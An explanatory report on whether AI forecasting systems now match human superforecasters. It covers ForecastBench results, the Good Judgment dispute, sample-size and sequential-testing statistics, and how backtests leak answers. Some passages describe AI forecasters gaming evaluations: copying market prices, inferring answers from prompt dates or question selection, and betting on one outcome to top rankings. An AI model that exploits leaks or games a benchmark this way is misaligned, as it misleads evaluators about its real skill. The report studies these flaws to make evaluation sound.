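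| January 2026 | about 0.085 | 0.102 (Grok 4.20 preview, tied with Cassi) | 0.017 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Grok 4.20 preview, tied with Cassi) | 0.017 |

The public's median forecast ranked 22nd in October 2025, down from second a year earlier. Bastani and colleagues themselves pointed out that GPT-4.5 ranked first among the models partly because it copied the market prices in its prompt.

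The systems that overtook it came from outside teams. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two very different designs with the same score in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI gave Grok the question and its usual search tools, ran it eight times and averaged the answers. Cassi's system broke each question into smaller ones, searched for news, and combined forecasts from several models. On market questions it then compared its forecast with the price, and a language model reviewed the forecast if the two differed a lot. This check improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap to the superforecasters.

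The Institute also extended the trend in a straight line to estimate when AI would match superforecasters. The October and January estimates were both November 2026. In March the estimate was pushed later, to March 2027, or May 2027 with the Brier Index. The two dates differ because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity on 16 July 2026, earlier than any of these dates but inside all of their 95% confidence intervals. It tested whether the leading systems differed from the superforecasters and obtained one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. None of the four values is low enough to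 reject equality at the usual 5% threshold, but they don't establish equality either, because a test with few questions can miss even fairly large differences. The superforecasters' market score, which is half of their overall score, is based on 57 resolved questions.

AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system and an anonymous entry became the first AI systems to rank above them on market questions. The Institute gave this result more weight because market questions often require judgment about one-off events. By Dominus's figures, the lead on 10 August was one index point (76.6 against 75.6), and the confidence intervals of the two adjusted scores overlapped almost entirely. The Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

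### The dispute with Good Judgment

Good Judgment replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint was that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with a human baseline from a single exercise in 2024. The Institute had conceded in its own announcement that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it had promised a new superforecaster round for the autumn. The superforecasters were predicting 2024 events with 2024 information, so the age of their forecasts does not make them worse. But the chain of comparisons linking the two sides gets longer each year, and superforecasters who now use AI tools might do better than they did then.

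Good Judgment also argues that the exercise put the superforecasters at a disadvantage because they faced many questions in a short time and, as it wrote in April, did not work in teams. The claim about teams is too strong, because the second half of the exercise included a group stage. Good Judgment's July description, "working largely alone", is more accurate. The paper's figures give some support to the complaint about time. Eight forecasts on each of 200 questions, shared among 39 people, is about 41 questions per person in nine days, and a dataset question could need forecasts for several dates. Good Judgment says that even a basic client commission has at least 16 superforecasters per question, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. The 2024 baseline is therefore probably below what superforecasters can achieve under better conditions, but nobody has measured by how much.

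A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Forecasting Research Institute also posted its October results, made the opposite objection, that the comparison favors the superforecasters because their entry is the median of a crowd, while the AI entries on the leaderboard were single models. This matters less now that the leading AI systems average several forecasts of their own.

The choice of questions is harder to settle. Good Judgment says that dataset questions suit machines, which can look up long histories and calculate how often a figure has risen. It also says that the templates and sources are now public, so developers can tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time. The Institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on these questions, so it treats market questions as the better test. It also plans to update the dataset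 questions. But some market questions also depend on looking things up. Good Judgment's examples are whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record.

Both sides accept that the benchmark covers only binary questions, and Good Judgment notes that most of its clients' questions are not binary. The resolved questions are also mostly short-term, since a ten-year question from the 2024 round won't resolve until 2034. Good Judgment's remaining complaint about the questions is that AI systems can copy market prices. This applies partly to the superforecasters as well, because they also saw the prices.

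The number of AI entries also gives AI an advantage. In February 2026 the Institute published a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent who warned that, with enough attempts, some system would beat the baseline "by chance". The Institute's full report includes the same caution.

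The effect can be large. Suppose 100 systems are each truly 0.01 behind the superforecasters, and the standard error of each comparison is 0.008. About ten of them would appear ahead. Dominus counted 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test, so the best-placed system has probably had some luck. Such a lead can also be unstable. On the preliminary leaderboard, four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April. Good Judgment called this noise in a small sample. By July, however, 17 entries stood above the superforecasters, including several from companies other than Google. Luck could still lift many entries at once, because they share the same questions, but with more systems near the top, the claim of parity depends less on any one of them.

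### The promised superforecaster round

A new round in which AI systems and superforecasters answered the same questions, as they did in 2024, would remove most of these difficulties. The Institute had published no results from such a round by early December 2026. On 19 November, after talking to people at the Institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. For ForecastBench, he cited the July announcement.

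Good Judgment doubts that the new round will help if it repeats the old format. It would prefer a continuing contest in which both sides can update their forecasts on questions proposed by public and private decision-makers. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to a contest that gives both sides the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules. None had accepted when he wrote in July.

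### What a log-loss version would need

The Institute already publishes the individual forecasts and answers needed to calculate a log-loss version. The published Brier scores are not enough to work out log losses.

It would also need a floor for the probabilities. Vaticinus Research, which used log-likelihoods on ForecastBench data to measure what models add to the market price, clipped probabilities at 0.001. The choice of floor matters more than usual here because half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, according to Dominus, and forecasters are most likely to give extreme answers on those questions. If a forecaster says 0% about something that happens, a floor of 0.01 instead of 0.001 reduces the loss by 2.30 nats. Over 57 questions, that reduction changes the average loss by 0.040, more than the bots' average regret of 0.025 against the Pros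 on binary questions in spring 2026.

The difficulty of a market question would become the log loss of its market price. Subtracting that from a forecaster's log loss gives the forecaster's regret against the market, and the difference between two such regrets estimates the AI's regret against the superforecasters. For example, suppose the market gave the actual outcome of a 2024 question 80% and the superforecasters gave it 85%. Their regret against the market is ln(0.80/0.85), or −0.061. On a 2026 question, the market gave the actual outcome 60% and an AI gave it 63%, a regret of −0.049. The AI's estimated regret against the superforecasters is therefore 0.012 nats. For dataset questions, the Institute would have to refit its model of forecaster and question effects to log losses. The estimates would be less stable, because one confident wrong forecast can dominate a question's average.

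Readers could not interpret such a figure as odds or relative winnings, because the two sides gave probabilities to different events. Without a shared list of questions to sum over, they would also have only an average per question, not a true cumulative total. The 2024 models avoid these problems because they answered the same questions as the superforecasters, so anyone with the published forecasts could calculate their cumulative log-loss regret directly.

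## How many questions a verdict needs

A human team and an AI of equal skill will almost never finish a season with the same regret, because regret depends on how events turn out as well as on the quality of the forecasts. The spring 2026 gap between bots and Pros was so small that Metaculus would have needed about 1,650 shared questions, rather than the 99 it had, to detect it reliably.

### Where the noise comes from

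On a binary question, regret can take only two values, one if the answer is Yes and another if it is No. If the human team gives Yes a probability h and the AI gives it a, the distance between the two values is

D = ln(h/(1 − h)) − ln(a/(1 − a)),

which is the disagreement between the forecasts measured in log odds. If the true probability is q, the variance of the regret is q(1 − q)D².

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, the human team forecasts 80% and the AI forecasts 85%. The AI's expected regret on this question is 0.009 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.14, about 15 times as large. The AI's forecast is worse, but it gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is on about 80% of such questions.

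The comparison would be much noisier if the two sides answered different questions. On a question like this, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.55 nats for the human team and 0.69 for the AI, so the difference between their losses on two separate questions has a standard deviation of 0.89. When both answer the same question, this falls to 0.14, because an unlikely outcome raises both losses and most of the increase cancels. Without pairing, the comparison would need about 40 times as many questions per side to be equally precise. ForecastBench recovers part of the benefit of pairing by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty.

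The Brier score behaves the same way. *Foresight Arena* derives a variance of 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² for the difference between the Brier scores of an agent and a market price b. The difference is always zero for an agent that copies the price, so its results have no noise but provide no evidence of skill. For events with a 50% chance and forecasts 15 percentage points from the price, the paper calculates that detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes 348 independent predictions, 0.01 takes 1,392 and 0.005 takes 5,567. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of predictions needed. In the paper's simulation, three agents built around the true probabilities were only 0.003 to 0.005 ahead of the market after 350 predictions, and none of these leads was statistically significant.

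MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, reaches a similar figure for two people in a prediction contest. If their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points over 100 questions, the gap between their average Brier scores has to exceed about 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

### What 99 questions could detect

The same calculation can be done from the 95% interval that Metaculus published for spring 2026, which runs from −4.87 to 2.37 points per question. Half its width is 3.62 points. Dividing by 1.98, the multiplier for a 95% interval with 99 questions, gives a standard error of 1.82 points. Multiplying that by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points, or 0.18 nats, for a single question.

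The number of questions needed to detect a true gap g, when the standard deviation is s, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/g)² ≈ 7.85 × (s/g)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists, which statisticians call 80% power. With s = 18.15 points:

| True gap per question | In nats | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.10 | 26 |
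| 5 points | 0.05 | about 100 |
| 2.5 points | 0.025 | about 410 |
| 1.25 points (spring 2026 result) | 0.0125 | about 1,650 |
| 0.26 points (summer 2026 result) | 0.0026 | about 38,000 |

If the Pros' true lead in spring was 1.25 points, a season of 99 questions had only about a 10% chance of producing a significant result. Had the Pros forecast all 297 scored questions, the chance would still have been only about 22%. At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting 1,650 questions would take more than five years. The models and the bots built on them would have changed many times by then, so the pooled result would not describe any actual system.

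The earlier seasons needed far fewer questions because the gap was larger. For Q2 2025, the same steps give a standard deviation of about 42 points. Even with that much noise, a verdict on a 20-point gap takes only about 34 questions, and the season had 93. The standard deviation has since more than halved. The variance of regret grows with the square of the disagreement, so the bots' forecasts have probably moved closer to the Pros'.

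Cumulative regret has the same problem. If the average gap per question stays the same, the total grows in proportion to the number of questions, while its standard error grows only with the square root of that number. After 99 questions, the spring total was 1.2 nats, with a standard error of 1.8. After 1,650 questions at the same rate, it would be about 21 nats, with a standard error of 7.4.

### One miss can outweigh a season

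These calculations assume that the average is close to normally distributed, which is questionable for log loss. If the Pros give an event a 5% chance, the bots give it 0.1%, and it happens, the bots' regret on that question is ln(0.05/0.001), or 3.9 nats, which is over three times the cumulative gap for the whole season.

If this miss had replaced a question on which the two teams tied, the bots' average for spring 2026 would have fallen from −1.25 to about −5.2 points. The result would still not have been significant, because the miss would also have raised the standard deviation from 18 to 43 points, giving an interval from about −13.8 to 3.4. In an ordinary significance test, a very large miss lowers the bots' average but also increases the estimated noise.

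The opposite error is harder to notice. In seasons without a confident miss, the interval will be too narrow and will favor the overconfident side. Metaculus gave no interval for the 21 continuous numeric questions in spring because the sample was small and the scores failed a test of normality. Dropping the worst question doesn't solve the problem, since log loss is meant to penalize confident misses. Publishing the total with and without its largest term is more informative because it shows whether the verdict depends on one event.

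### Questions that share a cause

The sample-size formula also assumes that the regrets on different questions are independent. A sudden war could move the price of petrol, several stock prices and an election result, so bots that had underestimated the chance of war would do worse than the Pros on all of these questions at once.

If the questions fall into groups of m, and the regrets within each group have a correlation r, then n questions are worth only

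n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 99 questions in groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 50. A faint correlation across the whole set does even more damage. If every pair of regrets had a correlation of 0.02, 99 questions would be worth 33 and 1,650 would be worth 49. No number of further questions from the same period would bring the figure above 50.

What matters is how correlated the regrets are across questions, not how correlated the events are. If both sides give a war the same probability, its outcome changes both their losses by the same amount and leaves the difference unchanged. Nobody has published an estimate of this correlation for the Pro questions. Metaculus gives related questions lower weights elsewhere, but not in the Pro set, and its interval treats all 99 Pro questions as independent.

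A forecaster can also exploit a cause that many questions share. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that must predict political and economic events of 2025 in September 2024, before the US presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible winners, but it would have a better chance of topping the ranking if it picked one winner and answered every question as if that result were certain.

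In their worked example, a hidden fair coin decides whether a whole series of flips will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%. One gambler always says two-thirds and another always says one-third. Over 100 flips, the gambler who guessed the hidden coin correctly finishes on average 5.7 nats ahead of the honest forecaster, and the other finishes 17.4 nats behind. A gambler therefore finishes about 5.9 nats behind on average, yet in a long enough series one of the gamblers almost always comes first and the honest forecaster second. With 400 flips, an ordinary test that treats the flips as independent would usually find the winner's lead significant.

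People do gamble this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who arranged their answers to maximise their chance of winning. MacKay describes a milder version in the football tournaments run by the mathematics department at York, where a player in second or third place near the end has reason to give bolder probabilities than they believe. MacKay, once leading with a few games left, switched to more cautious forecasts, which turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds that the player in second place had been submitting all along.

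It is unclear whether language models gamble like this, and Paleka and colleagues note that current models are not very consistent from one question to the next. But a benchmark that tests many models could still favour one that happens to lean the right way on the period's main event. They propose testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date and events, so that any one election affects only one period. The Metaculus seasons come close to this design. A bot team that matched the Pros over several seasons would be more convincing than one that did so over the same number of questions in a single season.

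### Checking the results as they arrive

Ordinary tests are valid only if the number of questions is fixed in advance, but forecasting questions resolve one by one, so an analyst can watch the running score and stop when it seems decisive. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally accurate forecasters over 600 events. They used a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but let the analyst stop after 150, 300 or 450 events if the result was already significant. The false alarm rate rose to 12%, and it reached as much as 15% across their simulations.

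Testing each season separately creates a similar risk of a false positive. If two teams were equally skilled throughout and a reader tested six seasons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 26%.

Henzi and Ziegel replace the test with a bet. Suppose the claim under test is that the Pros are at least as good as the bots on every question. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and, before each answer is known, chooses a fraction λ between 0 and 1 to stake against the claim. The sceptic's money is then multiplied by

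E = 1 + λ × (Pros' loss − bots' loss) / M,

where M is the amount by which the Pros would win if the answer favoured them. For example, the Pros give Yes 60%, the bots give it 70%, and λ is 0.2. If the answer is No, the Pros win by 0.288 nats and the sceptic keeps 80% of the money. If it is Yes, the bots win by 0.154 nats and the sceptic's money grows by 10.7%.

If the claim is true, no bet has a positive expected profit, so the sceptic's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The same argument limited an AI's lucky lead over an oracle. The 5% limit holds however often anyone checks the balance, so an analyst can stop and reject the claim as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

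This method works with log loss as long as every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the sceptic can never lose more than the stake. Its main weakness for tournaments is that rejecting the claim it tests, "at least as good on every question", shows only that the bots were better on some questions. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on every other day. With enough data, a powerful test of this kind would reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, even though the rival is clearly better overall.

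Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average difference in score so far, and put an interval around it that holds at every moment at once. After t questions, the interval is

average difference ± u(V)/t.

V is the sum of the squared distances between each difference and the average of the differences before it, so it measures how noisy the comparison has been. The function u grows slightly faster than the square root of V. This makes the interval somewhat wider than an ordinary one, but the probability that the true average ever falls outside it is at most 5%.

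They tested this on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. The betting odds had the better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 per game. The interval for this difference excluded zero only after about 10,000 games.

The guarantee requires a limit on the size of each difference, so with log loss the analyst has to clip the probabilities. The interval then stays valid, but the clipped score is no longer proper. On Metaculus's binary questions the limit is 6.91 nats, large enough to make the method nearly useless for a season. With the function that Choe and Ramdas use by default, u can't fall below about 51 nats at the 95% level. Over 99 questions the interval would extend at least 51 points either side of the average, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary interval. Showing a gap of 1.25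 points would take at least 4,100 questions.

Choe and Ramdas offer two alternatives for unbounded scores. One is an interval that needs no fixed limit but is only approximately valid, though the approximation improves as the sample grows. The other rescales the score difference so that it has a limit on one side, which is enough to test whether a forecaster is worse than a chosen rival.

Tournaments add a further difficulty because forecasts on later questions are due before earlier answers arrive. Henzi and Ziegel extend their bets to handle delayed answers, but lose some power. Choe and Ramdas also have tests for this case, but say that finding a powerful one, with an interval to match, remains a challenge. For a season with a fixed end date, the simplest valid approach is still to calculate one ordinary interval at the end.

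### The best of many entries

Luck alone can put the best of many bots ahead of the Pro team. Suppose 100 bots are each exactly as accurate as the Pro team, and each comparison has a standard error of 1.8 points. If their errors were independent, the best bot would finish about 4.6 points ahead on average. Real bots share questions and often share models, so their errors are correlated and the lead would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

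One correction is to demand stronger evidence from each entry by dividing the 5% allowance for false alarms among all the entries. With 100 entries, each is tested at 0.05%, and the number of questions needed to detect a 1.25-point gap rises from about 1,650 to about 3,900. Choosing the entry on one set of questions and scoring it on another, as Metaculus does for its bot team, takes fewer questions.

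The number of questions matters for ranking bots as well as for comparing them with humans. The ten best bots in the spring 2026 tournament averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, and their intervals averaged about 8.5 points wide. Metaculus concluded that none of the ten was clearly better than the others, even with 297 questions.

### No significant gap is not equality

An early study shows how a small sample can lead to a claim of parity with human forecasters. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 binary questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The tournament ran from October 2023 to January 2024, and 925 people made forecasts in it. The researchers asked each model each question three times within two days of the question opening, then compared the median of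 all the answers with the median human forecast at about the same time.

The models' median had an average Brier score of 0.20 and the human median had one of 0.19 (p = 0.85). *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) accurately describes the two crowds as statistically indistinguishable, but 31 questions are too few to reliably detect anything but a large difference. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the difference that runs from a lead of about 0.07 for the models to one of about 0.09 for the humans. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting that the models were worse only if their true score had been at least about 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The human crowd's advantage over that 50% baseline would not have been significant either.

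The analysis was also less precise than it could have been. Schoenegger and colleagues used a test with 60 degrees of freedom, which treats the two crowds' scores on the 31 questions as separate groups. A paired test on the 31 differences would have removed the noise that both crowds shared.

An equivalence test is designed to support a claim of parity. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. One test must then reject the possibility that the AI is worse by at least the margin, and another that it is better by at least the margin. In effect, the 90% interval for the gap must lie entirely within the margin on both sides. With too few questions the interval is too wide to fit, so a small sample no longer leads to a finding of parity by default.

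Schoenegger and colleagues ran an equivalence test after seeing their data, and both parts were significant (p = 0.017 and p = 0.040). Their margin was 0.081 in Brier score, which they called "quite wide". That is about three times the gap of 0.026 between the best model and the superforecasters in ForecastBench's 2024 round. It is also wider than the 0.06 between the human crowd and a constant forecast of 50%, so with enough questions, a forecaster who always answered 50% could have passed as equivalent to the crowd. The margin came from a statistical convention for a medium-sized effect, not from a judgment about how large a difference in accuracy matters.

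GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd. It was the best of twelve models on 31 questions, and the study found no significant difference between its score and the human crowd's.

The same test applies to the Metaculus seasons. The 90% interval for spring 2026 runs from about −4.3 to 1.8 points, so the data support equivalence within 4.3 points. With a gap that large, the Pros could typically give the actual outcome 60% where the bots gave it 57.5%. Metaculus warned that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie". The summer interval is wider and supports equivalence only within about 5.6 points. If the two teams were equal and the noise stayed at its spring level, it would take about 700 questions to show equivalence within 2 points and about 2,800 to show it within 1 point.

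## Backtests and leaked answers

At 99 shared questions a season, it would take years of Metaculus tournaments to detect a gap of one or two points. In a backtest, researchers avoid the wait by having an AI system forecast as of a past date, on events whose outcomes they already know, and scoring its answers the same day. They can also ask far more questions. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) scored their system on 1,610 forecasts for prediction-market questions, and FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* contains 2,386 questions. If those questions were independent and as noisy as the ones in spring 2026, researchers could reliably detect a gap of about one point with 2,386 questions, compared with about five points with 99.

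Human forecasts are harder to obtain. Nobody can ask superforecasters today what they would have thought in July 2024, so a backtest can compare an AI with people only if someone recorded human forecasts at the time. BTF-3 has no human forecasts and ranks AI systems only against one another.

The other difficulty is leakage, which is possible because the answer already exists when the AI makes its forecast. The superforecasters made their forecasts before the event, so a leak lowers only the AI's loss, and the AI's regret falls by the same amount.

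### How few leaks reverse the result

Suppose an AI's log loss averages 0.05 nats per question more than a human team's when no answers have leaked. On each leaked question, the AI assigns 99% to the actual outcome and the humans assigned 70%, so the AI's regret is ln(0.70/0.99), or −0.347 nats. If 12 of 100 questions leaked, its cumulative regret is 88 × 0.05 − 12 × 0.347, or 0.24 nats, so it is still behind. If 13 leaked, its cumulative regret is −0.16 nats, and it appears to be ahead.

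The table gives the number of leaked questions in 100 that would put the AI ahead. Fewer leaks are enough if the AI's true deficit is smaller or the outcome was more surprising.

| True regret per question (nats) | Humans gave the leaked outcomes 70% | Humans gave them 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.148 (bots against Pros, binary questions, Q2 2025) | 30 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.025 (bots against Pros, binary questions, spring 2026) | 7 | 2 |

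Leakage that a backtest could tolerate in 2025 can therefore decide the result now that the two sides are close.

A partial leak of the answer can give an AI most of the benefit of a full one. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a partial leak as one that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w, so the Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w). Half a leak (w = 0.5) gives 75% of the benefit of a full one, and w = 0.3 gives 51%. Under log loss, the benefit also depends on the honest forecast. If that was 70% for the actual outcome, half a leak raises it to 85% and gives 54% of the full benefit. If it was 10%, half a leak raises it to 55% and gives 74%.

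### Training data past the cutoff

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end, and backtesters usually keep only questions that resolved after it. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model saw nothing later. A cutoff may describe only the main body of training text, and the model may also have trained on examples of user preferences that the developer collected later and that contain some news.

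Paleka and colleagues give an example of a possible leak from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers also told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which the two governments had announced only a week earlier. The researchers cannot confirm that this was a leak, because newspapers had already discussed a November visit during October and the model could have guessed the day.

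The software around a model can also leak answers. Anthropic's Claude app reportedly gave its model, which had a cutoff of November 2024, standing instructions that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

A model's release date is a firmer limit than its stated cutoff, because a model whose weights no longer change cannot contain later events. Using the release date leaves fewer questions, and Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise. Some developers publish no cutoff. For three such models, FutureSearch asked about events with known dates, told the models to answer "unknown" rather than guess, and took the last month each model got right as its cutoff. Two of the models had named cutoffs months away from the measured ones.

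Training a forecasting model on resolved questions creates another leak. The answer to a question about who won an election also reveals who won the primary in the winner's party. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the model has then always been trained on events up to just before each question, so it learns to forecast only a short way ahead.

### Search results from after the event

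Most forecasting systems search for news, and in a backtest the search should return only what existed on the simulated forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result had a publication date of 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October. Publishers update pages without changing the publication date, and comments, sidebars and advertisements show current content.

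Alur and colleagues found the same fault in commercial search services. They asked one about the share price of the fashion company Tapestry as of 21 July 2024, and it returned the July 2025 price from a live display on a financial website. Another search about a chess player's rating returned a current Wikipedia page with results from five months after the intended date.

A search engine can also leak later information when every page it returns is old, because it ranks old pages using present-day information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. This is weaker evidence than the Nobel case, since nobody can check how the engine would have ranked those pages in 2018. But a system that forecast pandemics from such results would have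 a hint that no human had at the time.

Filtering out pages with later information removes some of these leaks but can introduce bias. If an article originally pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the filter discards the page, along with the misleading evidence that a forecaster would have seen at the time. Revisions to data series cause a similar problem. Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

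### Questions chosen because they had resolved

A question about whether something will happen before 2036 can resolve Yes at any time, but it usually cannot resolve No until 2036. If researchers collect questions that resolved by early 2024, those with distant deadlines will nearly all have resolved Yes. A dataset Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 includes "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another dataset's questions were trivial for the same reason.

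Even 3.8% of questions can matter. If human forecasters gave such outcomes 30% and an AI that had noticed the pattern gave them 95%, each of these questions would lower the AI's regret by 1.15 nats. Averaged over the whole dataset, that is a reduction of 0.044 nats per question, nearly enough to cancel a true deficit of 0.05 nats per question.

Some researchers have language models use news reports to write questions about past events. This produces a different bias because news mostly covers things that happened. One question from such a dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this before somebody found the body. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the dataset's questions were too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. They found that weak classifiers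 could exceed 80% accuracy on its binary questions. The dataset includes questions altered to have the opposite answer, but these only partly solve the problem.

### Prompts that reveal the date

An AI can exploit a deadline more reliably if it knows the date of the test. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster that knows it is 2025, and that the question has already resolved, can work out that the answer is No. It can do the same if the prompt gives a resolution date earlier than the deadline. Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only questions for which researchers could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test.

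Lu tested a "narrative" prompt that revealed the resolution date by asking the model to write a conversation between two famous forecasters set on that day. This does not seem to have helped, since o3's Brier score was 0.1985 with this prompt and 0.1352 when she asked for a forecast directly. Alur and colleagues gave their system the market's originally posted closing date and withheld the actual resolution date.

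### Halawi and Lu

Halawi and colleagues provided the standard early backtest. A language model wrote a few search queries, read the articles it found and gave a probability. The questions had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, after the models' stated cutoffs. Lu reports that on about 900 questions GPT-4 beat random guessing, with a Brier score of around 0.20, but did worse than the human crowd, which scored 0.149. The search had a date limit, but answers could still have leaked through pages edited later and through modern search ranking. The set also kept questions that resolved early. These leaks would mostly have helped the AI, so they do not undermine the conclusion that the crowd was better.

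Lu tested twelve newer models on 464 Metaculus questions, 334 from July to September 2024 and 130 from October to December. The best model, o3, scored 0.1352 on the main set. She concluded that frontier models appeared to have passed the human crowd but remained well behind experts.

Her evidence for the first part is weak. The crowd's score of 0.149 comes from Halawi's dataset, so the crowd and the models answered different questions, and regret can't be calculated. She also cites the general public's score of 0.121 in ForecastBench, which would put o3 behind the public.

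Lu's comparison of o3 with experts sets a median against a mean. The Pros' 0.0225 is the median of their scores, while o3's 0.1352 is an average over questions. A forecast of 15% for an event that doesn't happen scores exactly 0.0225, so this is probably the Pros' score on a typical question, without the few large misses that dominate an average. The Pros' mean score was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's, but the difference is about one standard error, too small to show which is better. The Pros also answered only 157 of the 334 questions. On the later set, they averaged 0.1222 over 41 questions and o3 averaged 0.1375 over all 130. A proper comparison would need o3's scores on the questions that the Pros answered.

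Lu handled leakage more carefully than most. For the 130 later questions, she collected the news on the day each question opened, which rules out leaks from pages edited later or from present-day search rankings. Scores hardly changed from the main set, for which she had collected the news afterwards. o3 scored 0.1375 on the later questions and 0.1352 on the main set. The standard error of that difference is about 0.018, however, so a moderate leak in the main set could have gone unnoticed. The questions resolved 38 days after the forecast on average, so few could have had distant deadlines. Her protection against leaks through training data was weaker. The DeepSeek models' stated cutoff was three days before the first question opened, and OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after the events had happened.

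### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, has the best-documented claim to have matched superforecasters in a backtest. It runs a language model, usually o3, ten times. Each run searches the news independently and produces a probability. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the runs and searches further to resolve them. Because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, a formula then multiplies the log odds of the combined forecast by √3, which moves 60% to about 67%.

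The table gives its Brier scores, with p-values from paired tests.

| Question set | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Comparator | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2024 round | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecasters: 0.1110 | 0.15 |
| Market questions from that round | 76 | 0.0753 | Superforecasters: 0.0740 | 0.43 |
| ForecastBench, updated version | 602 | 0.1099 | Superforecasters: 0.1152 | 0.09 |
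| Actively traded markets, April–May 2025 | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price: 0.1106 | 0.06 |
| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.1002 | Market price: 0.1111 | Not significant |

Alur and colleagues called the system "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, meaning they found no significant gap. They also applied the √3 correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, and the AI stayed ahead even with the correction factor most favorable to the humans.

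The AI scored worse than market prices on the large set of actively traded markets, although it had beaten them on ForecastBench's 76 market questions. The 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 markets at five dates each, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent forecasts would.

Answers do not appear to have leaked through training, because both cutoff dates the report gives for o3, October 2023 and May 2024, fall before the first questions. To check for leaks through search, Alur and colleagues had a language model flag results that contained later information, and checked 502 responses by hand. The model caught 16 leaks, missed nine and wrongly flagged 65 clean responses. They estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained leaks. As a severe test, they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, and its Brier score rose only from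 0.1159 to 0.1166.

That is much less than the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters in the first row. But the detector missed nine of 25 leaks, so it may have missed others. If missed leaks had cut the Brier score from 0.16 to zero on 11 of the 498 questions, they would account for the whole lead.

Question selection may also have leaked information about the answers. The ForecastBench sets include a few questions with distant deadlines that resolve as soon as the event happens, and the traded-market set includes only markets that settled within a seven-week window. Withholding the true resolution dates makes this information harder to use.

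The same team also reported a false success caused by leaks. When it replaced o3 with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the Brier score on the traded markets fell to 0.1076, better than the market price. The team then found that 17% of the model's news queries had leaked information about the event, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and rejected the score as a "mirage".

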